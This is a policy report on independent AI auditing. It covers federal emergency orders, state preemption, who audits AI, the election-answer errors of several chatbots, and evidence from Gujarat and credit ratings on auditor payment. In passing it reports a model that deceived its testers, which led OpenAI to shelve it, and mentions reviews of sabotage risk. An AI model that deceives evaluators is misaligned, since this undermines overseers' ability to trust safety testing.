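The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could later challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

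An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise a developer could avoid the order by making a small change and releasing the model under another name.

Trump's June order on cyber testing gives officials no such powers. But the threshold for using those powers would be high. The deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might not have met that threshold, because a model can deceive its testers without being about to cause a catastrophe.

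The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would partly address the worry that an administration could use safety powers against companies it dislikes, though the Secretary of Commerce is also a political appointee.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, his proposal would guarantee officials time to examine a model before the public could use it, but it would also delay releases, even of models that turned out to be harmless.

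### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act targets. Lawyers would probably argue over whether "new" covers laws that states had already passed.

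States could still regulate deployers, protect children and set rules for their own use of AI. New York City's bias audit requirement would remain in force because it applies to employers as deployers. California's registry might too, since it regulates auditors rather than developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

A single national rule would spare developers separate audits in several states, and the adequacy review goes beyond anything Illinois requires. But the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to arrange their first federal audit. Illinois could therefore lose its power to require audits up to a year before any federal duty replaced it. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state law in force until the matching federal duty began.

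## Who carries out the audits, and what qualifies them?

In most places, anyone can sell AI audits. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have one every year. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) exaggerates slightly in saying that the state's law "describes a profession that does not exist". Hundreds of firms already sell checks on AI, but they come from very different trades, none of which covers everything that lawmakers want auditors to examine.

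| Type of auditor | Examples | Good at | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist bias audit firms | BABL AI, DCI Consulting Group | Hiring statistics and discrimination law | Depend on data from employers and vendors |
| Large accounting firms | EY, KPMG | Checking records and controls, with plenty of staff | Little experience of measuring harm |
| Cybersecurity assessors | Schellman, Irregular | Security controls and simulated attacks | Discrimination and wider social effects |
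| Non-profit evaluators | METR | Testing what frontier models can do | Small teams, which need the developer's consent |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Classified knowledge, with no fee from the developer | Narrow remit and no power to insist on access |
| Academics | Researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon | Inventing methods and publishing them | Usually study few systems, and slowly |
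| Uninvited auditors | Innovating for the Public Good | Choosing their own questions | See only what the product puts out |

Desai, who runs Schellman, divides the field into technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls and evidence. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

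For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 audit practitioners and experts, who wanted auditors to understand the technology, the law and risk management. Few people know all three well, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists. (Groves also led the earlier study of New York's bias auditors.) For the hospital chain's hiring tool, a statistician could calculate an impact ratio of 0.60, but it might take a lawyer to explain the consequences and a nurse manager to notice that the tool was penalising foreign qualifications.

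Auditors' experience also goes out of date quickly. One interviewee said that methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If so, an auditor trained on chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

Academics have tried to write a method that others could follow. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, produced interview questions for everyone involved in a system, from managers to the people it affects, a scoring rubric, and a report template. They tried these on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid, then interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves, so it is still unclear how well the method works when others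 use it.

Sources define "third-party audit" differently. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviews by people who have no contract with the company, and call a hired auditor a "second party". The British government counts any outsider as a third party, as do Kim and colleagues. Under a law that requires third-party review, the company may therefore be able to choose and pay its own auditor.

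### Certificates for people, accreditation for firms

A personal certificate shows that someone has completed a course or passed an examination. BABL AI and the non-profit ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors, and IAPP certifies people in AI governance, a broader subject. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warned that the quality of such certificates was hard to judge. None of the certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. ("Assurance" is the usual British word for audits, evaluations, impact assessments and similar checks.)

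One interviewee who worked on certification told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice, and some of them actually imply some capability." Experienced auditors can already find work and have little reason to sit an examination, so a certificate could become a sign that its holder is new to auditing. Interviewees disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many thought their own organisation was the best choice.

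Accreditation applies to a firm. A body such as UKAS checks that the firm can do a particular kind of work competently, impartially and consistently. A firm accredited to inspect companies' management procedures has not shown that it can test whether an AI model gives users help with biological weapons.

The British government also considered certifying individual audit methods, such as a procedure for measuring bias. Customers could then compare auditors more easily, but they might wrongly take a certificate to mean that experts agree on the method. Certification could also be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't take part because of the cost.

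The government decided to start with the people who carry out audits. In June 2026 it launched a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The consortium has a year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information auditors need. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes a professional register as a likely way to show who follows the code. *One year on*, a review of progress since the roadmap by the industry group techUK, reported that this work was under way.

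A register would help most if someone could remove bad auditors from it. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested that regulators should punish malpractice. Accountants have an advantage because their professional bodies already discipline members. ICAEW, one of those bodies, said in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* that the government's concern with independence, competence and ethics matched its own code.

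### What an ISO certificate proves

The best-known standard in this field, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. ISO, the international standards body, publishes it jointly with its electrical counterpart. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against the first. The hiring tool's developer could get a certificate like this:

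1. An accreditation body checks that a certification firm is competent and impartial, using ISO/IEC 42006. UKAS was running a pilot of accreditation for this kind of certification in 2025.
2. The certification firm examines the developer's management system under ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it checks that someone is responsible for AI risks and that the developer has a process for assessing them.
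3. The developer shows the certificate to customers such as the hospital chain.

No outsider has to test the hiring tool. The developer could have a well-documented process for assessing bias and still sell a tool that selects Black women at 60% of the rate of white women. The certificate would be accurate, but a hospital manager could easily take it to mean the tool was fair.

Several practitioners told Groves and colleagues that the standard is too loose even as a check on management. One auditor said a company could meet some requirements by doing almost nothing or an enormous amount, and "if I could build a Walmart between the two ..." Others thought an imperfect standard was better than none because it gets companies started. That is a reasonable argument for adopting the standard at a company that has never written down who approves its models, but it gives customers little reason to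 trust the product.

Some newer schemes examine the product more directly. Desai describes one, from the US accountants' institute and a company called AIUC, that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A pass would still cover only the behaviour that the testers tried.

The public may overestimate the checks that AI tools must pass. In a British survey cited by Groves and colleagues, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they go on sale.

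### Are there enough auditors?

Britain has the most detailed figures. The UK government estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance goods and services in 2024, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, sales minus bought-in supplies). Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The figure of 524 overstates the number of independent auditors, since it includes firms that sell software and other tools, and the roadmap describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market.

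The number of firms is growing, at least in security. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that a 2025 study found 66 providers of AI security and a 2026 study found 111. Long-range forecasts are much less reliable. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats an official estimate that the British assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly 19 times its 2024 size, but a techUK director quoted in the same announcement predicts sixfold growth over the next decade.

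Auditors seldom publish their prices, but the labour involved gives a rough idea. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which it charged nothing, took a little over half a year's work for one person. At the British assurance industry's average annual value added of about £80,000 per worker, that would come to a little over £40,000. Specialists who can test frontier models almost certainly cost more than the average assurance worker.

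Judging by the same figures, frontier audits don't need a large workforce. A review of that size at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take about three person-years in total. But METR examined only one question, and a full audit would also have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and the company's own controls. If full audits took ten times as much work, all six companies together would still need only about 32 people a year.

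But those 32 people would be hard to find, because they would need rare technical skills and no compromising ties to the developers, which presumably want to hire the same people. Smaller British assurance firms already report trouble attracting and keeping qualified staff. According to the UK government, research with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing, and firms mostly train their own auditors. The government has set aside £11 million for new methods of checking highly capable AI, but this may improve auditors' tools sooner than it eases the staffing problem.

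The arithmetic of a bias audit, by contrast, is easy to teach, and New York's experience suggests that carelessness among auditors is a bigger problem than a shortage of them. If the city began to enforce its law strictly, thousands of employers might want an audit at once, and they would have little besides price and reputation to help them choose an auditor.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

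Some useful testing comes from people no company hired. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. NPR reported in November that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If the testers asked every chatbot the same number of questions, the other four averaged roughly 8%.

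Such an error can deprive someone of their vote, but most of the audits lawmakers now propose for frontier developers would not cover it, because they focus on catastrophic risks. Voting rules are also difficult for a general auditor because they differ between states and often between counties, and change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, has also shown that hostile groups can influence chatbots' answers on topics where reliable information is scarce.

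Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. A developer interface, or API, lets other companies' software send questions straight to a model. Testers can use it to send hundreds of questions automatically, but it may leave out features that ordinary users get. For example, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI had added official information on registration, deadlines and polling places to the ChatGPT app, so a test that bypassed the app could miss this information.

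AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group that tested chatbots before state elections, also argues that access through an API does not allow fully realistic investigations. But Innovating for the Public Good reported comparable results from Claude's website. If so, testing through the API doesn't account for the errors. API results also matter because other companies build products on the same interface and may not add their own safeguards.

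The clearest way to settle such a dispute is to ask the same questions on the same day through both routes and publish both sets of answers. Testing the consumer version takes more work but is feasible. *AI and Elections*, by the US election-protection group States United, collected 402 answers in early 2026 from a free ChatGPT account, a private Google session and a Google account with a history of browsing election-sceptic material. The platforms did not consistently direct voters to authoritative sources in any of the three conditions.

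The answers may be improving. In January 2024, election officials, academics and journalists tested five models through their APIs and rated about half of the answers inaccurate, according to AIDP's *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024). The questions, models and scoring differed from those used in 2026, so the fall from about 50% to 14% is only a rough measure of improvement. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* also found fewer obvious errors, but advised voters not to rely on chatbots.

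Companies sometimes fix problems found by tests they did not request. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, and AlgorithmWatch says its work with Microsoft helped the company strengthen its safeguards. Microsoft was the only company that worked with the group.

### Is uninvited testing legal?

In the United States, uninvited testing is usually legal, but testers have little protection if a company objects. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned researchers who wanted to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to look for discrimination. A federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms of service in this way was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking. The Supreme Court also read that law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but did not decide whether a contract can make someone's access unauthorised.

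In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't clearly cover testing for biased or inaccurate answers, and it doesn't bind private companies. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge someone for asking a chatbot about polling hours, but the company is more likely to close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with data from volunteers' browsers.

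European researchers have a firmer right to data. The Digital Services Act requires large online services to give them access to public data. X broke this rule, among others, and it should now apply to ChatGPT too. But people talk to chatbots in private, so researchers may learn very little from public data about the answers chatbots give.

The ban on retaliation in the EU's code for general-purpose AI comes closer to what testers need, but the code mainly concerns large-scale risks. Developers could promise the same protection for tests of accuracy and bias if testers report dangerous flaws privately before disclosing them publicly and don't take other users' data.

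## Does payment by the audited company bias the findings?

Uninvited auditors have no obligation to the companies they test, but most laws and pledges on AI audits rely on auditors whom the company hires. There is good evidence that this arrangement can bias the findings. Most of that evidence comes from outside technology, especially from studies of pollution checks in India and credit ratings, though some of the research on credit ratings suggests otherwise.

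### How a company can influence its auditor

A company doesn't have to bribe an auditor to get a gentler report. It has at least seven other ways to influence one:

| What the company controls | How this can soften the findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | It can pick a lenient firm or drop a strict one | X replaced FTI with BDO after FTI found several failures |
| Fee | A low fee may not cover careful work | Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, often cost less than the necessary tests |
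| Repeat work | The auditor wants next year's job | A firm can audit the same platform for ten years under the Digital Services Act |
| Other services | The auditor has a consulting contract to protect | Some New York bias auditors also advise their clients |
| Scope | The auditor never examines the worst problem | Anthropic cancelled part of METR's review |
| Access | The auditor lacks the evidence for a firm finding | X's concerns about privileged information limited what FTI could collect |
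| Publication | Nobody outside reads a bad result | New York employers paid for bias audits and didn't post them |

These examples show that companies had the opportunity to hide problems, but they don't prove that anyone meant to. X, for instance, may have changed auditors for reasons unrelated to FTI's findings.

If someone else chose and paid the auditor, the company would lose much of its power over the auditor's income. The company could still narrow the audit's scope, limit access and withhold the results. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence even though it had paid METR no fee.

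### The experiment in Gujarat

Some researchers have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, changing the auditors' incentives might achieve little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing incentives works with the environmental regulator in Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

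Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

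Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the tests and inventing the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

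1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and a small profit. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the plants didn't have to pay.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

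Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The difference was large:

| | Plant hires auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. An invented reading just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) costs nothing to produce and probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

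In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. This is strong evidence that incentives mattered more than which firms were honest, although a firm may have sent different staff to different plants.

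Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

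The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

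### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment does not show that changing who pays would have worked by itself. Plants under the new rules had auditors who were randomly assigned, paid centrally at a higher fee, and re-checked. These changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each one separately.

The researchers doubt that any one part of the reform would have been enough. Without re-checks, better-paid auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. If the plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have looked for lenient ones, however the auditors were paid. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low could not have afforded to do the tests.

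Some evidence hints at the effects of separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors also became more accurate at plants outside the new rules after a surprise re-check there. The Gujarat evidence therefore supports checking auditors' work at least as much as changing who pays them.

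Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI audits differ in several ways. In their study, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expose a false reading. New York's bias audit is fairly similar, since a second auditor with the same applicant records should get the same impact ratio. But two honest experts could easily disagree about whether a frontier model's safeguards are adequate, so a bonus for matching the re-check might reward auditors for guessing what the other expert thinks.

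Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the market in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Far fewer organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. For complex work such as financial audits, the researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

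The effect of changing who pays also depends on how good the audits already are. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have been selling reports without careful checks, so they had a lot of room to improve. An AI auditor that already does careful work might change much less if someone other than the audited company paid.

### What happened when borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid the main American agencies, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies they rated. Because Moody's switched four years before S&P, researchers can compare the two.

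*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the typical borrower $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if it were trying to please them.

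But a higher rating is biased only if the borrower didn't deserve it. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) studied the same switch and found that ratings from agencies paid by issuers became better and earlier predictors of default, compared with ratings from agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits. He suggests that companies shared more private information with an agency under contract, which would explain why S&P's ratings rose.

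Both explanations may be partly true, since an agency could learn more about its clients and also judge the most valuable ones too generously. Bonsall's result weakens the idea that client payment simply makes judgements worse. The reports from Gujarat's auditors, whom the plants hired, showed no sign of a similar gain in knowledge.

### Does reputation keep paid reviewers honest?

An agency that gives too many good ratings to bad borrowers may lose investors' trust. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes a later study in which Bonsall, Karl Muller and others examined 537 companies between 2003 and 2015. The researchers found that the agencies' ratings were more accurate and timely for risky companies, where a mistake would be most embarrassing. Bonsall thinks the agencies put their best analysts on these cases. He accepts that the findings don't rule out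 inflated ratings elsewhere.

Reputation does not always prevent inflated ratings. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities that contributed to the financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of complex debt ratings within a single agency. The team that monitored the debt judged it more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

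Concern for their reputation does most to keep reviewers careful when their mistakes become public and people can trace those mistakes to them, as happens when an audited company goes bankrupt. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects a nurse, she will probably never know, and no one will blame the bias auditor. A frontier model might behave safely for years after a careless review because nobody has yet tried to misuse it in the way the auditor failed to test.

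More competition may not help either. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, reports that Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that credit ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. When clients choose the reviewer, a new competitor gives them another chance to find a favourable one. Governments that want more AI auditors should therefore also pay attention to auditing standards.

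*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a mainly theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on credit ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. A bank that needs a good rating to satisfy a rule may not care much whether the rating is right. Mandatory AI audits could create the same problem if companies want only the document the law requires. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that borrowers shop for high ratings but denies that banning issuer payment would by itself make ratings more accurate.

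### What factory inspections add

Clothing and electronics brands have long used private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when someone else did.

Auditors also found fewer violations if they had less training or experience, if the team was all male, or if a team member had audited the factory before. Payment is thus one of several causes of weak audits, and training could improve the findings even if the factory continued to pay.

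This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned the payer at random. Factories that paid for their own audits may have been better run, or may have wanted a certificate for several customers. The researchers also had no re-checks to show how many violations the auditors missed.

### HireVue and Pymetrics

The terms of a paid review can differ widely, as two early audits of hiring tools show. HireVue sells software that scores job interviews. Before New York City's law existed, it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021, HireVue announced the results and quoted the auditor as saying that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

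The audit was much narrower than this suggests. It covered one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers, and relied mainly on documents and interviews. Engler (2021), who read the audit, wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* that it did not support a general claim that HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit left out the facial analysis that critics had attacked and that HireVue said it was dropping. HireVue also set conditions for downloading the full report, so most of the public would have seen only the announcement.

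The auditor may have done everything it agreed to do. HireVue got a flattering headline because the audit's scope was limited and HireVue described the results itself. A different payer might not have prevented either.

Pymetrics, which assessed applicants with short computer games, hired researchers at Northeastern University for roughly $100,000. It gave them access to its source code and agreed to let them publish their findings. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the company's software checked its models against the four-fifths rule, as Pymetrics claimed.

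This arrangement was more open but still limited. The researchers and the company agreed in advance on the questions, which did not include whether the games identified people who would do the job well. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The paper did disclose the payment and the scope, so readers could judge the result for themselves.

### Evaluators that refuse the fee

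METR gets its money from donors and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. An evaluator with this arrangement doesn't have to worry about losing a fee, but it still has to worry about losing access, because a developer embarrassed by its findings may not invite it to test the next model.

Groups that can do much of their work without inside access depend less on invitations from developers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls this tension concerning but says that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" for Redwood.

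Shlegeris also separates reviews by whether readers can see the facts behind the conclusion. He says METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks relied on company secrets, while Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' written reasoning did not. Readers could check the reasoning in Redwood's review themselves. He notes that in some tests of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator, rather than the company, keeps part of the evidence private.

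An evaluator also has to decide how to rate a company that refuses access. If it gives its best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from keeping quiet, but assuming the worst makes its ratings less believable. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a site that rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff, who had inside information, found the site less credible as a result.

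The rules on publication therefore matter about as much as those on funding. For example, any of the four developers in METR's pilot could have withdrawn silently. Readers of such a report should ask who could have blocked its publication, as well as who paid for it.

### What does "independent" mean in the White House accord?

Desai objects that the accord calls for an independent auditor without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Stricter rules would probably bring more business to Schellman, her assurance firm.

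In Desai's example, which is still useful, a firm helps a developer design its safety controls, then agrees to a narrow review of those controls and issues a favourable report. The accord doesn't clearly rule this out, and customers might take the report as approval of the whole system. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the accord also doesn't ban financial interests between auditor and developer. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, independent checks on audit quality, and a clear statement in each report of what it left out.

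The companies may supply the missing definition themselves. According to Mascellino, they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. In the list of deadlines it published in December, as Stan reproduces it, the White House told each company only to "hire an external auditor". An external firm can still depend on the developer for most of its income.

### The case for hired auditors

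One argument for hired auditors is that they have more to lose than volunteers. A client or investor may be able to sue a firm whose careless audit costs them money. Accountants can also lose the right to practise. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors' work and fines them, although companies still pay their own auditors.

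This is a good argument for financial audits, but AI auditors face few of these pressures so far. New York City doesn't license bias auditors, and a rejected applicant can't sue the auditor for breach of contract because they have no contract with each other. The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, though they could lose their licences. Even in finance, Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported such a rule.

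The better defence of letting companies pay for their own audits is that paid auditors get more access. Pymetrics opened its source code to researchers it had hired, and Bonsall's results suggest that borrowers told more to rating agencies they paid. An uninvited auditor would not have seen the code or the borrowers' private plans. Companies are understandably more willing to share secrets with a firm that has signed a contract to protect them.

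But the contract does not have to include a fee. METR worked inside Anthropic without being paid by the company. A law can also require access, as the EU's AI Act will for notified bodies that need to see a developer's training data.

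## How could developers pay without controlling the audit?

A developer can pay for an audit without controlling it if someone else decides who carries out the audit, how much the auditor earns, and who receives the report. The last of these is easy to overlook. In summer 2026 AVERI, an auditing non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model on questions that Google could not see. AVERI took no fee, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but it gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. The test was mainly a trial of the method, and a useful one, but Google's customers learned nothing from it about the model's safety.

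The table shows who would normally make each decision under seven arrangements. A law could change some of the entries, especially in the last column.

| Arrangement | Who provides the money | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the auditor's fee | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer |
| Direct hiring from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, from firms the government approves | Developer and auditor | Developer, and usually a regulator |
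| Pooled fund that assigns auditors | Developers jointly | The fund | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Levy-funded public reviewer | Developers, by law | The public body, which can use its own staff | The public body | The public body |
| Insurance-led inspection | Developer, through its premiums | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Voluntary industry grants | Developers that wish to give | Grant-maker | Grant-maker | Grant-maker, and often the public |
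| General taxation | Taxpayers | Government | Government | Government |

Requiring developers to choose from a list of licensed auditors is better than letting them hire anyone, because it excludes the worst auditors. Connecticut's new pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations, and the FRONTIER Act would create federal licences. But a developer could still pick the most lenient firm on the list. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, adds that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would need much of the expertise it had hoped to rely on them for.

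Funding audits from general taxation removes any financial link between developer and auditor. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But taxpayers then pay to check some of the world's richest companies, and a new government can cut the budget. Voluntary grants are even less secure. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with a little over $10 million, can support research into better tests, but an auditor could hardly plan yearly reviews around gifts that may stop.

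### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund, inspired by Germany's response to a fatal steam boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. After the explosion, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the beginning of the inspection companies now known as TÜV.

Their AI Assessment Fund would work like this:

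1. The Frontier Model Forum brings the first companies together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.
2. Each company contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. Philanthropists can add to this.
3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This should also reduce the antitrust worries that arise when competitors pool money.
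4. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor, looking for a record in red teaming and good internal security, and approves a set of evaluation methods.
5. The fund, not the company, selects and pays the assessors. It moves them to another company after a set period.
6. Assessors get a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

A company paying 0.05% of its capital spending would pay $9.5 million a year if it spent $19 billion, and $50 million if it spent $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts with what large American companies pay for financial audits. In the long run, they also want formal accreditation, liability laws, and lower insurance premiums for companies that accept credible assessments.

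The plan deals well with the choice of auditor and the fee, but it is weaker on enforcement. A company that joined voluntarily could leave after a bad report, and sanctions would then mean little to it. Total spending on AI would also be a fairer measure than capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, however much AI it trains. The plan does not specify who would receive the reports, and AVERI's test of Gemini suggests that the founding rules should.

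Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, also want a pooled fund. A third party would run it, and neither the companies nor the verifiers would help govern it. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but under their proposal they would not control the money either.

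Kalkar and colleagues take the International Accord as one of their models. It grew out of an agreement between clothing brands and trade unions after the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people. Brands pay according to how much they buy, and the scheme's own inspectors check the factories and publish what they find. Brands and unions share control of the scheme, so the brands have more say than Kalkar and colleagues would allow those who pay.

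Their fund would also have to cover a wider range of products. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine AI in use, so a model might need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. It would be odd to make a frontier developer pay for an audit of every hospital's hiring tool. The developer could pay for checks on its model, and the companies that build and use the hiring tool could pay into a separate pool for checks on the tool.

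Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though several developers let it use their models for free. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies as other possible sources of money, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence. That caution is reasonable, since the Gujarat experiment is one of the few real tests.

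### A watchdog that the industry pays for

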